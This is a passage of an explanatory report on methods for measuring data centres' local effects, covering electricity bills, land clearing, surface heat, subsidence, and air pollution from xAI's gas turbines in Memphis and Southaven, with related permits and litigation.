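American grid operators publish wholesale electricity prices for thousands of points on their networks, so a resident can freely download the price history of the point nearest a data centre. Prices at two points diverge when the lines between them are full. A large new site can therefore raise the price on its side of a full line, but so can a heatwave or the closure of a local power station. Households rarely pay the price at their nearest point, because utilities average their costs over a wide area.

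PJM, the grid operator for 13 eastern states and Washington, D.C., pays power stations to be available when demand is highest, and customers across the region share the cost. PJM's independent market monitor estimated that new data centres that promise to cut their use in emergencies but bring no new power stations could add up to $5.48 billion a year to these payments, according to Bloomberg's *Flexible Power Use by US Data Centers is Fiction, Report Says* (2025). That would be about $82 a year for each of the roughly 67 million people PJM serves. A single 100 MW site, however, is less than a thousandth of PJM's peak demand of about 160,000 MW.

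The studies of household bills disagree. The consultancy Synapse Energy (2025) modelled the ComEd region and estimated that data centres would raise residential bills by 8.3%. Ngata and colleagues cite a projection of an extra $37 a month in Northern Virginia by 2040. EPRI's *Have data centers raised your electric bill* (2026) used past data, comparing states' electricity prices in 2015 and 2024 with the size of their data centre load. EPRI, a research institute that utilities fund, found no evidence that costs had shifted onto households, and found that costs per unit fall as demand grows.

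Both sides could be right. EPRI's price data end in 2024, before a sharp rise in PJM's capacity payments reached customers in 2025, and a state average can hide a badly affected area. The projections depend on how many proposed sites companies build. ComEd told a state senate hearing in April 2025 that it had 14 gigawatts of data centre projects in its queue.

The same data centre could raise or lower bills, depending on how much the utility spends to serve it. For example, a small utility that spends $100 million a year on its network and sells 1 billion kWh has a network cost of 10 cents per kWh. A data centre drawing a steady 57 MW would add about 500 million kWh a year. If the utility spreads all costs evenly and spends another $30 million a year to serve the site, the charge falls to 8.7 cents ($130 million ÷ 1.5 billion kWh). If it spends another $80 million, the charge rises to 12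 cents. At $50 million, the charge stays the same.

A group that wants to know how one site has affected electricity bills therefore needs to know the cost of the lines and substations the utility built for the site, and how much of that cost the site pays. Utility filings sometimes contain both. Rising bills alone are not enough to isolate the site's effect, because fuel prices, storm repairs and other new customers can also raise them. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid report that American electricity demand grew by 1.7% a year between 2020 and 2025, up from 0.1% a year between 2005 and 2019, and that both industry and data centres contributed. Billing rules also differ between countries, and Santos Filho warns against applying American projections to Brazil, where large customers may buy power under other arrangements.

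### Cleared land

Residents who start monitoring after a data centre is built can still get a baseline for the land from satellite archives, but they cannot get one for a well or the air. Sentinel-2 has photographed most places every few days since 2017, in pixels 10 metres across, and anyone can view its images in a web browser. In Newton County, Georgia, it is unclear when Meta cleared the forest near the Morrises' well. A series of cloud-free images should date the clearing to within a few weeks.

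Measuring the area means counting pixels, each of which covers 100 square metres. A site of 224 acres, the American average in 2024, covers about 9,000 pixels. Even if half the pixels along the edge are misclassified, the error for a square site of that size is only about 2%.

The main danger is comparing different seasons, because a ploughed field in March looks much like a construction site. In the summer of 2026, pairs of before-and-after satellite images that appeared to show data centres replacing forest spread on social media, and some viewers suspected this error. To measure the change properly, Janosov, in *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers*, examined 42 sites using a standard index of greenness:

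**NDVI = (near-infrared − red) ÷ (near-infrared + red)**

Healthy leaves reflect a lot of near-infrared light and little red. A crop that reflects 45% of near-infrared light and 5% of red scores 0.8 on a greenness index, while concrete scores close to zero. For each site, Janosov found the greenest month and made one cloud-free image a year from the weeks around it. The surrounding countryside served as a control, so the effect of a district-wide drought would mostly cancel out.

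Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana was about as green as its surroundings until 2023. By 2026 its greenness had fallen 0.53 below theirs, and the difference almost disappeared within about 250 metres of the edge. Fourteen of the 42 sites showed a substantial loss of greenness. But only about 6% of the roughly 51 square kilometres that the sites cover had been forest, while about 60% had been cropland and 26% was already developed.

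Janosov traced each site by hand, because automatic searches often picked a neighbour's building, but did not check the detected dates against construction records. The sample consists of the largest power users, which may not be the sites that take the most forest. But a residents' group needs to trace only one site and already knows where the fence is. The result could show that a builder cleared land beyond the permitted boundary or before receiving the permit.

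### Surface heat and air temperature

Satellites can measure land surface temperature, which is the temperature of whatever is visible from above, such as a roof, a road or a treetop. In *The data heat island effect*, Marinoni, Lio’ and colleagues (2026) used these measurements to look for warming around data centres worldwide. For sites outside dense cities, they compared the surface temperature after each data centre opened with the average for the previous five years. Temperatures rose by 2.07°C on average and by 9.1°C at the most extreme site. The researchers reported a rise of 1°C as far as 4.5 kilometres away and some effect out to 10 kilometres. They counted about 340 million people within that distance.

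Masley, a blogger on AI and the environment, makes the strongest objection, arguing that the satellites mostly recorded heat from new roofs and car parks. On a sunny day, these can be 20°C hotter than the grass they replaced. The study's pixels were 500 metres across. If a tenth of a pixel changes from grass to roof and tarmac, that difference raises the pixel's average temperature by 2°C, even if the site has no servers.

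Masley also checked whether waste heat could cause the warming the study reported. A 100 MW site could supply at most 12.5 watts per square metre to the land within 1.6 kilometres (8 million square metres), even if all its heat went into the ground. Keeping that land 1.5°C warmer, as the study reported, would take at least 15 watts per square metre. Most of the heat rises or blows away, and Masley estimates that the ground really warms by 0.02 to 0.05°C.

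This explanation does not easily account for why the temperature jumped in the month the data centres were recorded as opening, since builders finish the roof earlier. Masley admits to being puzzled by this. Waste heat does not explain a sudden jump well either, because operators add servers gradually. Marinoni and colleagues could have tested the two explanations by measuring new warehouses of similar size, but did not include any.

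The Uptime Institute, a data centre industry body, expects developers to face questions about the heat island effect at permit hearings. If a group cites the 2°C figure there as a rise in air temperature, the developer's consultant could easily expose the mistake. *Satellite-derived Land Surface Temperatures Strongly Mischaracterise Urban Heat Hazard (2025)* argues more broadly against using satellite temperatures to judge people's exposure to heat.

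Air temperature measurements show a smaller effect that doesn't reach as far. Arizona State University's *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026) describes how researchers drove cars fitted with fast-response thermometers around four data centres of 36 to 169 MW near Phoenix between June and October 2025. Several cars measured upwind and downwind at the same time, so the upwind readings served as the control. Air downwind was 0.7 to 0.9°C warmer on average and up to 2.2°C warmer at most, and the researchers could detect the difference up to about 500 metres from the perimeter.

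This is the best evidence so far that a data centre warms the air in the surrounding neighbourhood, but it does not separate the heat of the servers from the heat of the roofs and car parks, because the wind crosses both. Results from four desert sites in summer and early autumn may also not apply well to a cooler, windier place.

Two drivers with matched thermometers could repeat the test in an evening. They would need to compare the thermometers side by side first and swap them between the cars halfway through, since a constant error of half a degree would be almost as large as the effect.

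Satellites can still help if the study is designed more carefully. Virginia Tech students compared surface temperatures right around data centres with those in rings farther out, before and after construction (*Meet the Data Science for the Public Good team for this project*). Subtracting the change in the outer ring from the change near the site removes the effect of an unusually hot summer. The problem of new roofs remains unless the analyst also excludes the pixels that cover the site.

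Tracking surface temperature is easier with the American Landsat satellites, which record it every 16 days in 100-metre pixels, according to *HeatMat* (2026), a simulation study of Detroit. Raw Landsat images need corrections for the atmosphere and for how well each material radiates heat, which matters when metal replaces grass. USGS's *Land surface thermal feature change monitoring in urban and non-urban interface* (2025) offers ready-made annual temperature maps for 71 American urban areas since 1985. A determined volunteer can learn the skills. In *GEOG 580*, a student mapped changes in land cover and surface temperature in Loudoun County for a university course project.

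### Sinking ground

Pumping groundwater can make the land sink, because layers of clay compact as the water pressure in them falls. Radar satellites can measure this by bouncing a signal off the ground on each pass and comparing the returning waves. For Europe's Sentinel-1, whose waves are 5.6 centimetres long, a full cycle of difference means the ground has moved 2.8 centimetres towards or away from the satellite. Years of images can reveal movements of a few millimetres a year in areas tens of metres across. Buildings and roads give steady echoes, but farmland and active construction sites often do not.

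Sinking ground would be a sign of heavy pumping, but steady ground would not rule it out. In the earlier example, the water level in a well 1 kilometre from a site's pump dropped by 1.2 metres, in an aquifer with a storativity of 0.0002. The aquifer would release 1.2 × 0.0002 cubic metres of water under each square metre of land, so the ground could sink by at most about a quarter of a millimetre, which radar would miss. If thick clay released 50 times as much water, the ground could sink by up to 12 millimetres, which radar could detect. New buildings also settle under their own weight, so movement on the site itself is weak evidence of pumping.

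No published study appears to have used radar to look for subsidence caused by a data centre. Residents in Europe can look up ground movement on a free map from the European Ground Motion Service, and NASA's OPERA project produces similar data for North America.

### What each method takes

Prices here are rough, and "free" excludes the volunteers' time.

| Method | Cost | Skill | Resolution | Who has used it at data centres |
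|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting cooling units | Tens of dollars for an archive image, often hundreds for a new one | Recognising equipment, simple arithmetic | 30 cm pixels, power often within a factor of 1.4 | Epoch AI and commercial analysts |
| Adding up generators in permits | Usually free | Searching local records | Each generator | Researchers and journalists |
| Home power sensors | Free from some insurers, otherwise around $100 | None to install, an electrical engineer to interpret | One home | Households host them, a company and journalists analysed the data |
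| Price and bill analysis | Mostly free data | Economics, utility regulation | Price point, utility area or state | Consultants and research institutes |
| Cleared land | Free | A browser to look, mapping software to measure | 10 m pixels | Researchers, social media users |
| Surface temperature | Free | Mapping software and statistics | 100 to 500 m pixels | Researchers and students |
| Air temperature from cars | A few hundred dollars | Careful side-by-side checks | Street by street | Researchers |
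| Subsidence by radar | Free data | Specialist, unless a ready-made map exists | Tens of metres, a few millimetres a year | No known use |

None of these examples is strictly community-led monitoring. The Ting network comes closest to involving residents, but the households do not decide what the company does with the readings or who sees them.

Residents without mapping skills can start with Civitar's *Data center map with free, cited impact reports*. Civitar, a for-profit company, uses AI to assemble public data on more than 1,800 existing and proposed American sites and cites a source for every number. Where it knows a site's construction history, it compares vegetation, heat and groundwater before and after the site was built. The vegetation comparison is a reasonable first check, but a rise in surface heat could come from the new roof.

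## Air pollution near on-site power plants: Memphis and Southaven

xAI, which Elon Musk founded to build the chatbot Grok, powers its data centres with gas turbines near people's homes, first in Memphis, Tennessee, and then in Southaven, just over the state line in Mississippi. Lawyers, journalists, residents, city contractors and university researchers have all tried to measure the effect on the air. Their results look contradictory, mostly because they measured different pollutants in different places and at different times.

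### Turbines and permits, 2024 to 2026

xAI opened its first data centre, Colossus 1, in a former factory in southwest Memphis in 2024. According to TIME's *We Are the Last of the Forgotten*, the local utility could supply only 50 MW that August, a third of what the company wanted, so xAI brought in temporary gas turbines. The Shelby County Health Department, which enforces the federal Clean Air Act in the area, did not require permits for them. Sainz (2025), in *Elon Musk is spending billions on an enormous supercomputer facility in Memphis*, reported that officials cited an exemption lasting up to 364 days. A lawyer at the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a legal non-profit, said that no such exemption covers turbines.

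In May 2025 Colossus 1 began drawing 150 MW from the grid, and the Greater Memphis Chamber said the temporary turbines that had powered its first phase would be removed within two months. On 2 July the health department approved a permit for 15 permanent turbines, according to MLK50, a Memphis newsroom.

By then xAI was preparing Colossus 2, a larger data centre in Memphis with its power plant across the border in Southaven. That July, Mississippi's environment department decided that portable turbines were mobile sources, which need no air permit if they stay for less than 12 months. The first units arrived in August. In January 2026 the EPA restated its policy that turbines like these can need permits, but the state said the EPA's rule left the decision to state authorities. In March the state permitted a permanent plant of 41 turbines on the same site. All 41 must have selective catalytic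 reduction (SCR), which mixes ammonia into the exhaust and passes it over a catalyst to turn nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water.

xAI kept adding temporary turbines while it built the permanent plant. Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* reports 27 in January, according to the company, and 46 in May, 60 in June and 69 in July, according to the state. Those 69 turbines had a combined capacity of nearly 1.8 gigawatts, and only 14 had selective catalytic reduction (SCR). Musk's SpaceX bought xAI in early 2026 and now runs it as SpaceXAI.

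### Counting turbines from the air

In August 2024 SELC, which represents the civil rights organisation NAACP, sent the health department its *Letter to SCHD re xAI operating without permits*, which listed at least 18 turbines at Colossus 1. In March 2025 SELC obtained aerial photographs with the help of SouthWings, a non-profit that arranges flights. The photographs showed 35 turbines, while xAI had applied to run 15, according to Data Center Dynamics' *xAI doubles number of onsite gas turbines at Memphis data center*.

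In April the mayor of Memphis, Paul Young, said that only 15 of the turbines were in use. Thermal images taken that month showed heat coming from 33 of the 35.

In late January 2026, nearly two weeks after the EPA restated its policy, a reporter from the non-profit newsroom Floodlight repeated the method in Southaven, flying a thermal drone over the site. Floodlight's *A different set of rules* reported that 15 of the 27 unpermitted turbines were running, and that public records showed 18 had run at some point since November. The state's environment department did not deny that turbines were operating but said they were exempt, so the dispute became a legal one.

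A thermal image can show that a turbine is hot, which means it is running or has just stopped. It does not show how much power the turbine is generating, how many hours a week it runs or what it emits. Even uncalibrated images were enough to test the mayor's statement, because he had given a number of turbines and anyone could count the hot ones.

The number of turbines also matters legally, because lawyers can multiply it by the manufacturers' emission rates to estimate how much a plant could emit. A new plant of this kind needs a major-source permit if it has the potential to emit 250 tons a year of a regulated pollutant, whatever it actually emits. NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) put the potential of the 27 Southaven turbines at more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, nearly seven times the threshold. Tom's Hardware reports an allegation of more than 5,000 tons for the enlarged fleet.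 Both figures are the plaintiffs', and actual emissions would be lower if turbines stood idle, but even a large error would leave potential emissions above 250 tons.

### The city's two-day test

On 13 and 16 June 2025, contractors for the City of Memphis sampled the air for 10 to 13 hours a day at City Hall, a building in Whitehaven and a church in Boxtown, the neighbourhood closest to Colossus 1. They tested for particles and for gases including nitrogen dioxide, sulphur dioxide, benzene and formaldehyde. The city called the results "definitive and reassuring", according to Memphis Flyer, although the city's news release also described them as a snapshot.

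Krystal Pollitt, a Yale epidemiologist who studies air pollution, told MLK50 that the wind had blown from the wrong direction. Boxtown lies about 4 kilometres east of Colossus 1, so a sampler there catches the exhaust only when the wind is roughly westerly. The wind was mostly from the south or south-south-west, although the contractors' field notes record a west wind on the first evening, so the church may have been downwind for a few hours. The contractors also placed the samplers poorly, putting the church one under a staircase and the Whitehaven one against a brick wall, where air does not flow freely.

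The test's detection limits were an even bigger weakness. The equipment could not detect particles below 31 to 42 µg/m³, depending on the sample. The federal annual standard for PM2.5 is 9 µg/m³, so fine particles could have been at three times that level without being detected. The detection limit for sulphur dioxide was 86 to 120 parts per billion, above the federal one-hour standard of 75. The nitrogen dioxide result is more informative because the equipment could detect about 20 parts per billion, well below the annual standard of 53. It found none, so levels at those three spots were low on those two days.

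Critics also objected that the city had not tested for ozone, which regularly exceeds federal limits around Memphis. Ozone readings would help show whether the region's air is healthy, but a reading at the church would have been little help in judging the turbines at Colossus 1. Fresh exhaust uses up ozone near the stack, and new ozone forms over several hours as the exhaust drifts away in sunlight.

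### Modelling that found little change

Three environmental health researchers at the University of Memphis, Jia, Naser Titu and Batbaatar, had already calculated what the turbines should add to the air. In *Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens*, they ran the emissions that xAI had reported to the county through an EPA-recommended model of how pollution spreads. They estimated concentrations in Boxtown and in Riverview, a neighbourhood 11 kilometres north-east of the site. In the model, PM2.5, which was already above the national limit, rose by about 1%. Sulphur dioxide, carbon monoxide and nitrogen dioxide stayed well within their standards.

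The conclusion depends on the accuracy of the company's figures, a condition that Daily Memphian's *Professor says xAI turbines don't affect air quality* included. Jia also acknowledged "huge uncertainty" in the modelling, according to TIME. In a model like this, the added concentration of a directly emitted pollutant rises in proportion to emissions. If twice as many turbines ran as the researchers assumed, the 1% would become about 2%. That would still be a small increase, so the number of turbines alone does not overturn the finding for particles.

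Jia and colleagues checked the model against measurements in two ways, but both were weak tests. They compared satellite estimates of PM2.5 before and after 1 September 2024 and found no significant change, but normal month-to-month variation would hide a 1% rise. The "before" period may also include some turbine exhaust, because at least 18 turbines were on site by late August. They also say that the model's predictions for particles, nitrogen dioxide, carbon monoxide and formaldehyde closely matched the June 2025 test. But nearly every laboratory result in that test was below the detection limit, so it could show only that the predictions were not far too low.

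Joshua Fu and Zhixu Sun of the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, analysed satellite data on nitrogen dioxide for TIME. After they adjusted for weather, average levels were 3% higher after June 2024 than before. The highest hourly value rose by 79% in the area around the data centre and by 9% in Boxtown, but a single unusual reading can change a maximum considerably. Fu and Sun also said that the nearby Allen gas power station, which had been running more, probably contributed. Their analysis justifies further study, but it is not strong evidence that the turbines caused a large change.

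Emissions from the turbines at Colossus 1 may have been too low for a satellite to detect clearly. TIME reported that the turbines could emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, or about 125 to 205 kilograms an hour if they all ran constantly. Researchers studying Southaven by satellite later estimated that they could detect a change there of about 100 kilograms an hour or more.

### Three community monitoring sites

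South Memphis had gone more than a decade without a government air monitor, and the nearest county station was 15 to 20 miles from some of its neighbourhoods. In July 2025 a local group, Memphis Community Against Pollution, announced that it would spend $250,000 on its own monitoring network. It worked with the Center for Engagement, Environmental Justice, and Health (CEEJH), a non-profit research group. Residents hosted the sensors, and the two organisations planned to train them to install the equipment and interpret the readings.

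*Community air monitoring project finds South Memphis is regularly exposed* (Stephenson, 2026) presents its main results for 11 November 2025 to 11 March 2026. PurpleAir sensors recorded PM2.5 every hour at three sites, in Boxtown, the Westwood/Whitehaven area and Southaven. Before that, the researchers ran the sensors beside the county's official monitors for a month. They also applied the EPA's correction to the raw PurpleAir readings. A more expensive instrument, the QuantAQ Modulair, measured larger particles and ozone.

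PM2.5 averaged more than 15 µg/m³ at the Westwood/Whitehaven site and was above 9 µg/m³, the level of the annual standard, in 75% of hours. Across all three sites, it was above 9 µg/m³ in 62% of hours, so if each site recorded the same number of hours, the other two were above that level a little more than half the time. Ozone exceeded the limits only in peaks about every five days, but the researchers expect more of it in summer, when there is more sunlight.

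The share of hours above 9 µg/m³ is easy to misread because particle levels vary through the day, so a place that meets the annual standard exactly would still be above that level in a large minority of hours. Some coverage also confused the annual and daily standards. MLK50's *Southwest Memphis air monitors reveal no relief from elevated pollution, researchers find* (2026) said that levels had exceeded the daily limit of 35 µg/m³, but the figures of 62% and 75% refer to the annual standard.

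CEEJH's researchers noticed that PM2.5 often stayed high overnight, when traffic is light, and took this as a sign of industrial pollution. That is possible, since the highest readings came from a site near railway lines and industrial buildings. But cold, still nights also trap smoke and exhaust near the ground, whatever their source. In July 2025 the team said wind measurements would let them trace pollution "to the precise facility", and that analysis is due in a later report.

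### The health department's objections

The Shelby County Health Department challenged the data, and Memphis Flyer published the department's objections alongside replies from Vivek Ravichandran, who directs research at CEEJH. The department first objected that the highest daily averages came on cold, humid days, when PurpleAir sensors may read too high. Ravichandran answered that the EPA's correction adjusts for such biases.

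Both have a point, because the correction allows for humidity but rests on little data from damp days or from this region. Cold, calm weather also raises real particle levels, so high readings on those days are not necessarily errors. For the true average at Westwood/Whitehaven to be 9 µg/m³, the corrected sensor would have to read at least 6 µg/m³ too high for four months. That is unlikely, since corrected sensors in the Philadelphia test were off by only about 1 µg/m³ on average. A smaller bias could still change the result at the other two sites, where readings were closer to 9 µg/m³. The team could test whether the results hold by applying a correction made for the south-eastern states.

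The department also said that one comparison with official monitors was not enough, and that the sensors needed regular checks. It checks its own monitors every month. Ravichandran replied that the project's methods resembled quality assurance plans that were already approved. Regular checks are good practice, especially as the project continues. But drift is unlikely to explain much over four months, and the ageing sensors in Philadelphia read too low, not too high. Running the sensors beside the county's monitors for a second month at the end of the campaign would have answered the objection with little extra work.

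The department's strongest objection was that a short-term average must not be compared with the annual standard. Officials judge compliance with that standard on three years of data from approved monitors. Ravichandran accepted that four months of data could not replace that calculation, but argued that the comparison still gave some indication of long-term exposure.

The department is right that the project cannot show a breach. But a simple calculation shows what the winter readings imply. If Westwood/Whitehaven averaged 15 µg/m³ for four months, the other eight would have to average 6 or less for the year to come in at 9:

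(4 × 15 + 8 × 6) ÷ 12 = 9

That would require unusually clean air for a city neighbourhood with this much industry. The readings are a good reason to put an official monitor there, and the department planned to reopen a South Memphis station in June 2026.

It also pointed out that none of the area's official monitors had recorded levels above EPA standards in 2026, and that air in the "moderate" category is not unhealthy for most people. This conflicts less with the community's results than it appears to, because the moderate category for PM2.5 runs from just over 9 to 35 µg/m³. A neighbourhood could stay at 15 µg/m³ all winter and rate as moderate every day. Ravichandran cited a study of more than 60 million older Americans that linked long-term exposure, even at low levels, with higher mortality.

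### One household's monitors in Southaven

Taylor Logsdon lives with her husband and children in Colonial Hills, a neighbourhood near the Southaven plant. She put two air monitors outside her front door and a third on top of her camper van, and helped form a residents' group, the Southaven Safe and Sound Coalition. Her work is the closest of the efforts here to community-led monitoring in the strict sense.

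Scientific American reported that a preliminary analysis of four months of readings found PM2.5 around the house above the EPA's daily standard about a third of the time. That would be very surprising, because the standard, 35 µg/m³, is more than twice the average at the most polluted of the three community sites, and the official monitors had recorded no breach of it that year.

The reported readings have several possible explanations. If the monitors are PurpleAir units and nobody corrected the data, a reported 35 µg/m³ could actually be about 18. Someone may have confused the daily standard with the annual one, as happened in Memphis. Or there may be another source near the house, such as a neighbour's grill or construction dust. Three monitors on one property can show whether one of them is faulty, but they share the same weather, the same nearby sources and probably the same bias. Running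 one of them beside an official monitor for a few weeks would narrow the possibilities. Even accurate readings could not show how much of the pollution came from the turbines.

### Nitrogen dioxide from space

Nitrogen dioxide absorbs certain colours of sunlight. A satellite can measure how much of that light is missing from the sunlight the ground reflects, and researchers use this to calculate how much of the gas is in the column of air below. NASA's TEMPO instrument takes these measurements over North America every daylight hour, in pixels of about 2 by 4.5 kilometres, and the data are free.

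Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026) used TEMPO to estimate the Southaven plant's NOx emissions in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*. They rotated each cloud-free image so that the wind always blew in the same direction, then averaged two weeks of images at a time to make a faint plume stand out from the noise. They subtracted the average image from December 2024 to June 2025, before any turbines arrived, to remove the rest of the city's pollution. They then multiplied the amount of gas across the plume by the wind speed to get the plant's emission rate.

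They then tested the method on seven American power stations that measure their own emissions continuously. Its estimates were too low by an average factor of 1.78, so they scaled up the Southaven figure from 489 to 870 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour. The scaled figure is the average after February 2026, with an error of about 165 kilograms an hour either way. They first detected a plume in December 2025.

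The rate of 870 kilograms an hour is about 19 times the 47 that the state's permit would allow. This doesn't show that the company broke the permit, because the permit covers the 41 permanent turbines and the plume came from the temporary ones, which had no such limit. The ratio does show how much dirtier the temporary plant is than the one the state approved.

In *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined whether the change at Southaven was unusual. They compared the air within 5 kilometres of the turbines with the air in a ring 10 to 20 kilometres away, at the same hours and on the same calendar days as in 2024 and 2025. From April to July 2026, nitrogen dioxide near the plant rose about 49% from its earlier level. In August and September the rise was more than twice as large. Data from TROPOMI, an instrument on a European satellite,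 also showed an increase, and across 656 urban locations in the United States, that increase was the most unusual change in any year since 2020.

They also worked through the other explanations:

- A gas power station 1.5 kilometres away and the Allen plant both emitted slightly more than before, but it would take about 75 times their combined emissions to produce the rise.
- Construction had begun before the turbines arrived, and nitrogen dioxide did not rise then. The same method found no increase at a large data centre under construction in Louisiana.
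- The extra gas lay downwind of the turbines and was strongest when the wind was weak, as it should be with a local source.
- The rise grew with the fleet. It stayed small while capacity was below 0.7 gigawatts, until March 2026, and increased by a similar amount for each extra 100 MW of turbines without SCR.

This is much stronger evidence of causation than anyone has produced for a data centre's effect on a well, because it includes a baseline, hundreds of control sites and a dose that changed over time.

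The two teams disagree about how much the turbines emit. Qiang and colleagues calculated each turbine's emissions from its model, size and running time, and got a total of about 216 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour for April to July, a quarter of the MIT-led team's figure. Records of gas deliveries in late summer implied 181 to 309. The MIT-led team's figure is hard to reconcile with the turbines' specifications. It implies that the turbines without SCR emitted about 0.93 kilograms per megawatt-hour, even if they ran at full power all the time. Tests at another site on two turbines of a type common in the fleet found less than 0.4. Either the turbines perform far worse than expected or the satellite method overestimates their emissions. Even 216 kilograms an hour is more than four times the rate in the permanent plant's permit.

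About 116,000 people live where nitrogen dioxide rose most, two-thirds of them in Tennessee and three-quarters of them Black. That area has no regulatory nitrogen dioxide monitor, and the nearest one, 25 kilometres away, had reported no data for 2026 by May. Qiang and colleagues estimate that the fleet causes about 4.4 early deaths a year, more than 80% of them outside Mississippi. The estimate nearly doubles if it is based on a different study of how particles affect mortality. Both figures come from modelling the particles that form from the exhaust, not from recorded deaths.

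Satellites can take these measurements only in cloud-free daylight, and they measure a column of air rather than the air at street level, so neither study can show whether anyone in Southaven breathed nitrogen dioxide above the federal standard. Gauld and colleagues say their method could not detect a plant that emitted 47 kilograms an hour, so if the permanent turbines meet their permit, the method should no longer detect the plume.

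### Why the particle sensors could not point to the turbines

A gas turbine without selective catalytic reduction (SCR) emits a lot of nitrogen oxides and relatively few particles. Some of the nitrogen oxides later turn into fine particles (PM2.5), but this takes hours, and by then the wind has usually carried them a long way. Only half the deaths in the model by Qiang and colleagues occur within about 150 kilometres of the plant. PM2.5 also comes from traffic, wood smoke, factories and distant power stations, so the background is high everywhere.

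The 1% increase in fine particles (PM2.5) that the University of Memphis researchers predicted would be hard to detect with a PurpleAir sensor. If the background is 10 µg/m³, the increase adds 0.1 µg/m³, while a corrected sensor has a typical daily error of about 3 µg/m³. Nitrogen dioxide lasts only hours in the air, so it stays concentrated around its source, and at Southaven it rose by about half.

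The community's sensors also had no readings from before Colossus 1 opened, and three sites are too few to compare upwind and downwind air in every wind direction. The satellite researchers could go back to images from 2019 and look at the whole region.

The same differences explain most of the apparent conflict between the results:

| Evidence | Plant in question | Period | What it covered | Result |
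|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Colossus 1 | From September 2024 | Mainly PM2.5, from company figures | About 1% increase |
| Fu and Sun, for TIME | Colossus 1 | Before and after June 2024 | Nitrogen dioxide by satellite | Average up 3%, peak up 79% |
| City of Memphis | Colossus 1 | Two days, June 2025 | Gases and particles, without ozone | Almost nothing above detection limits |
| Community monitors | None singled out | November 2025 to March 2026 | PM2.5, larger particles and ozone | PM2.5 above 9 µg/m³ in 62% of hours |
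| Gauld and colleagues | Southaven | August 2025 to August 2026 | Nitrogen dioxide by satellite | 870 kg of nitrogen oxides an hour after February |
| Qiang and colleagues | Southaven | April to September 2026 | Nitrogen dioxide by satellite | Up by about 49% in April to July |

The turbines at Colossus 1 had a combined capacity of 421 MW, and Southaven's had more than four times that by July 2026. A finding that Colossus 1 added little PM2.5 to Boxtown in 2025 is therefore compatible with a large rise in nitrogen dioxide at the much bigger Southaven plant 15 months later. The community campaign ended in March 2026, just before the Southaven fleet's main expansion, so its readings could not have captured the effect.

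### What followed

The photographs of Colossus 1 had the clearest effect, though not on their own. After SELC threatened to sue, the health department approved the 15 permanent turbines, with SCR and a limit of 2 parts per million of nitrogen oxides in the exhaust. The temporary turbines were removed at about the same time. xAI had already applied for the permit before the photographs appeared, and the new grid connection reduced its need for temporary power. The NAACP and another group, Young, Gifted & Green, appealed against the permit on 16 July 2025, according to NAACP (2025).

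Similar turbines soon appeared in Mississippi. An SELC lawyer told Floodlight that xAI would "copy and paste" what it had done in Memphis. More than 300 people came to the state's hearing on the permanent Southaven plant in February 2026, and everyone who spoke opposed it. The state granted the permit the next month. The Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities* describes an April letter in which Senator Sheldon Whitehouse cited the thermal images from Memphis and said that the EPA had taken no action.

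The NAACP and its Mississippi branch sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech on 14 April 2026, under the part of the Clean Air Act that lets citizens enforce it. They asked the court to stop the turbines until the company had permits, and to impose penalties for each day of violation. In June the Department of Justice intervened on xAI's side, arguing that shutting off the power to Colossus 2 would threaten national security.

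On 19 October, Judge Debra Brown rejected the department's attempt to end the case, according to Jones's *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims* (2026). On 30 October, the judge also refused xAI's request to dismiss it. *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX's Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the judge found the NAACP has the right to sue. The judge also held that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's federally approved air rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). That removes much of the state's basis for exempting them, but the court has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law.

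The first temporary turbines were reaching the end of their 12 months. On 30 July 2026 a Mississippi commission signed an agreement with MZX Tech that set dates for retiring all 69. The company also accepted emissions monitoring (Hardiman, 2026, *SpaceXAI agrees to emissions monitoring for MS power plant*), but this falls well short of what the permanent plant must do. Qiang and colleagues found that the temporary turbines run without continuous measurement of nitrogen oxides in the exhaust or any monitoring of the surrounding air. The agreement bars new temporary units after 15 July 2026 but does not cap total emissions.

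Its timetable also removes the cleaner machines first. The units with SCR must be removed by the end of 2026, but a September amendment lets most of the others stay until some point between March and July 2027. Qiang and colleagues calculate that the turbines still authorised in January will emit about 16% more nitrogen oxides per unit of capacity than the December fleet. They suggest reversing the order, which would need no new equipment.

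Readings from residents' sensors contributed little to any of these decisions. The NAACP sued a month before the community report came out, and its case is based on the number of turbines and their potential emissions. The satellite studies appeared after the July agreement, and both relied on the list of turbines published with it. The health department won a $411,000 EPA grant for its South Memphis station before the community's sensors were installed, though years of complaints about the missing monitor may have helped secure the grant. Aerial counts by professional lawyers and journalists did influence events.

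Residents will have a better chance to measure the turbines' effect on nitrogen dioxide when the turbines are retired. If turbines without SCR caused most of the rise, levels near the plant should drop clearly once they are gone. Neighbours could put up diffusion tubes in Colonial Hills and in a similar neighbourhood farther away during the winter of 2026–27, then repeat the measurements in the same months a year later. Unlike the satellites, the tubes would measure the air at street level. Weather would be an unlikely explanation for a fall near the plant but not at the control site.

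## Noise: residents' readings and what a sound measurement needs

People near the Southaven turbines complain about the noise as well as the exhaust. Residents have measured noise more often than any other effect of data centres, since a meter is cheap and the sound reaches their bedrooms. Most of the noise comes from cooling fans and chillers, but transformers, generators and sometimes turbines add to it. The record is weak by scientific standards. Two Harvard researchers, Bray and Dominici, found no peer-reviewed measurement study of any named American site, as they reported in *Noise Emissions from Hyperscale AI Data Centers* (October 2026).

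### Why a hum can pass the limit

The decibel (dB) scale is logarithmic. An increase of 10 dB means ten times the sound energy, which most people hear as roughly twice as loud. Two equal machines together are 3 dB louder than one.

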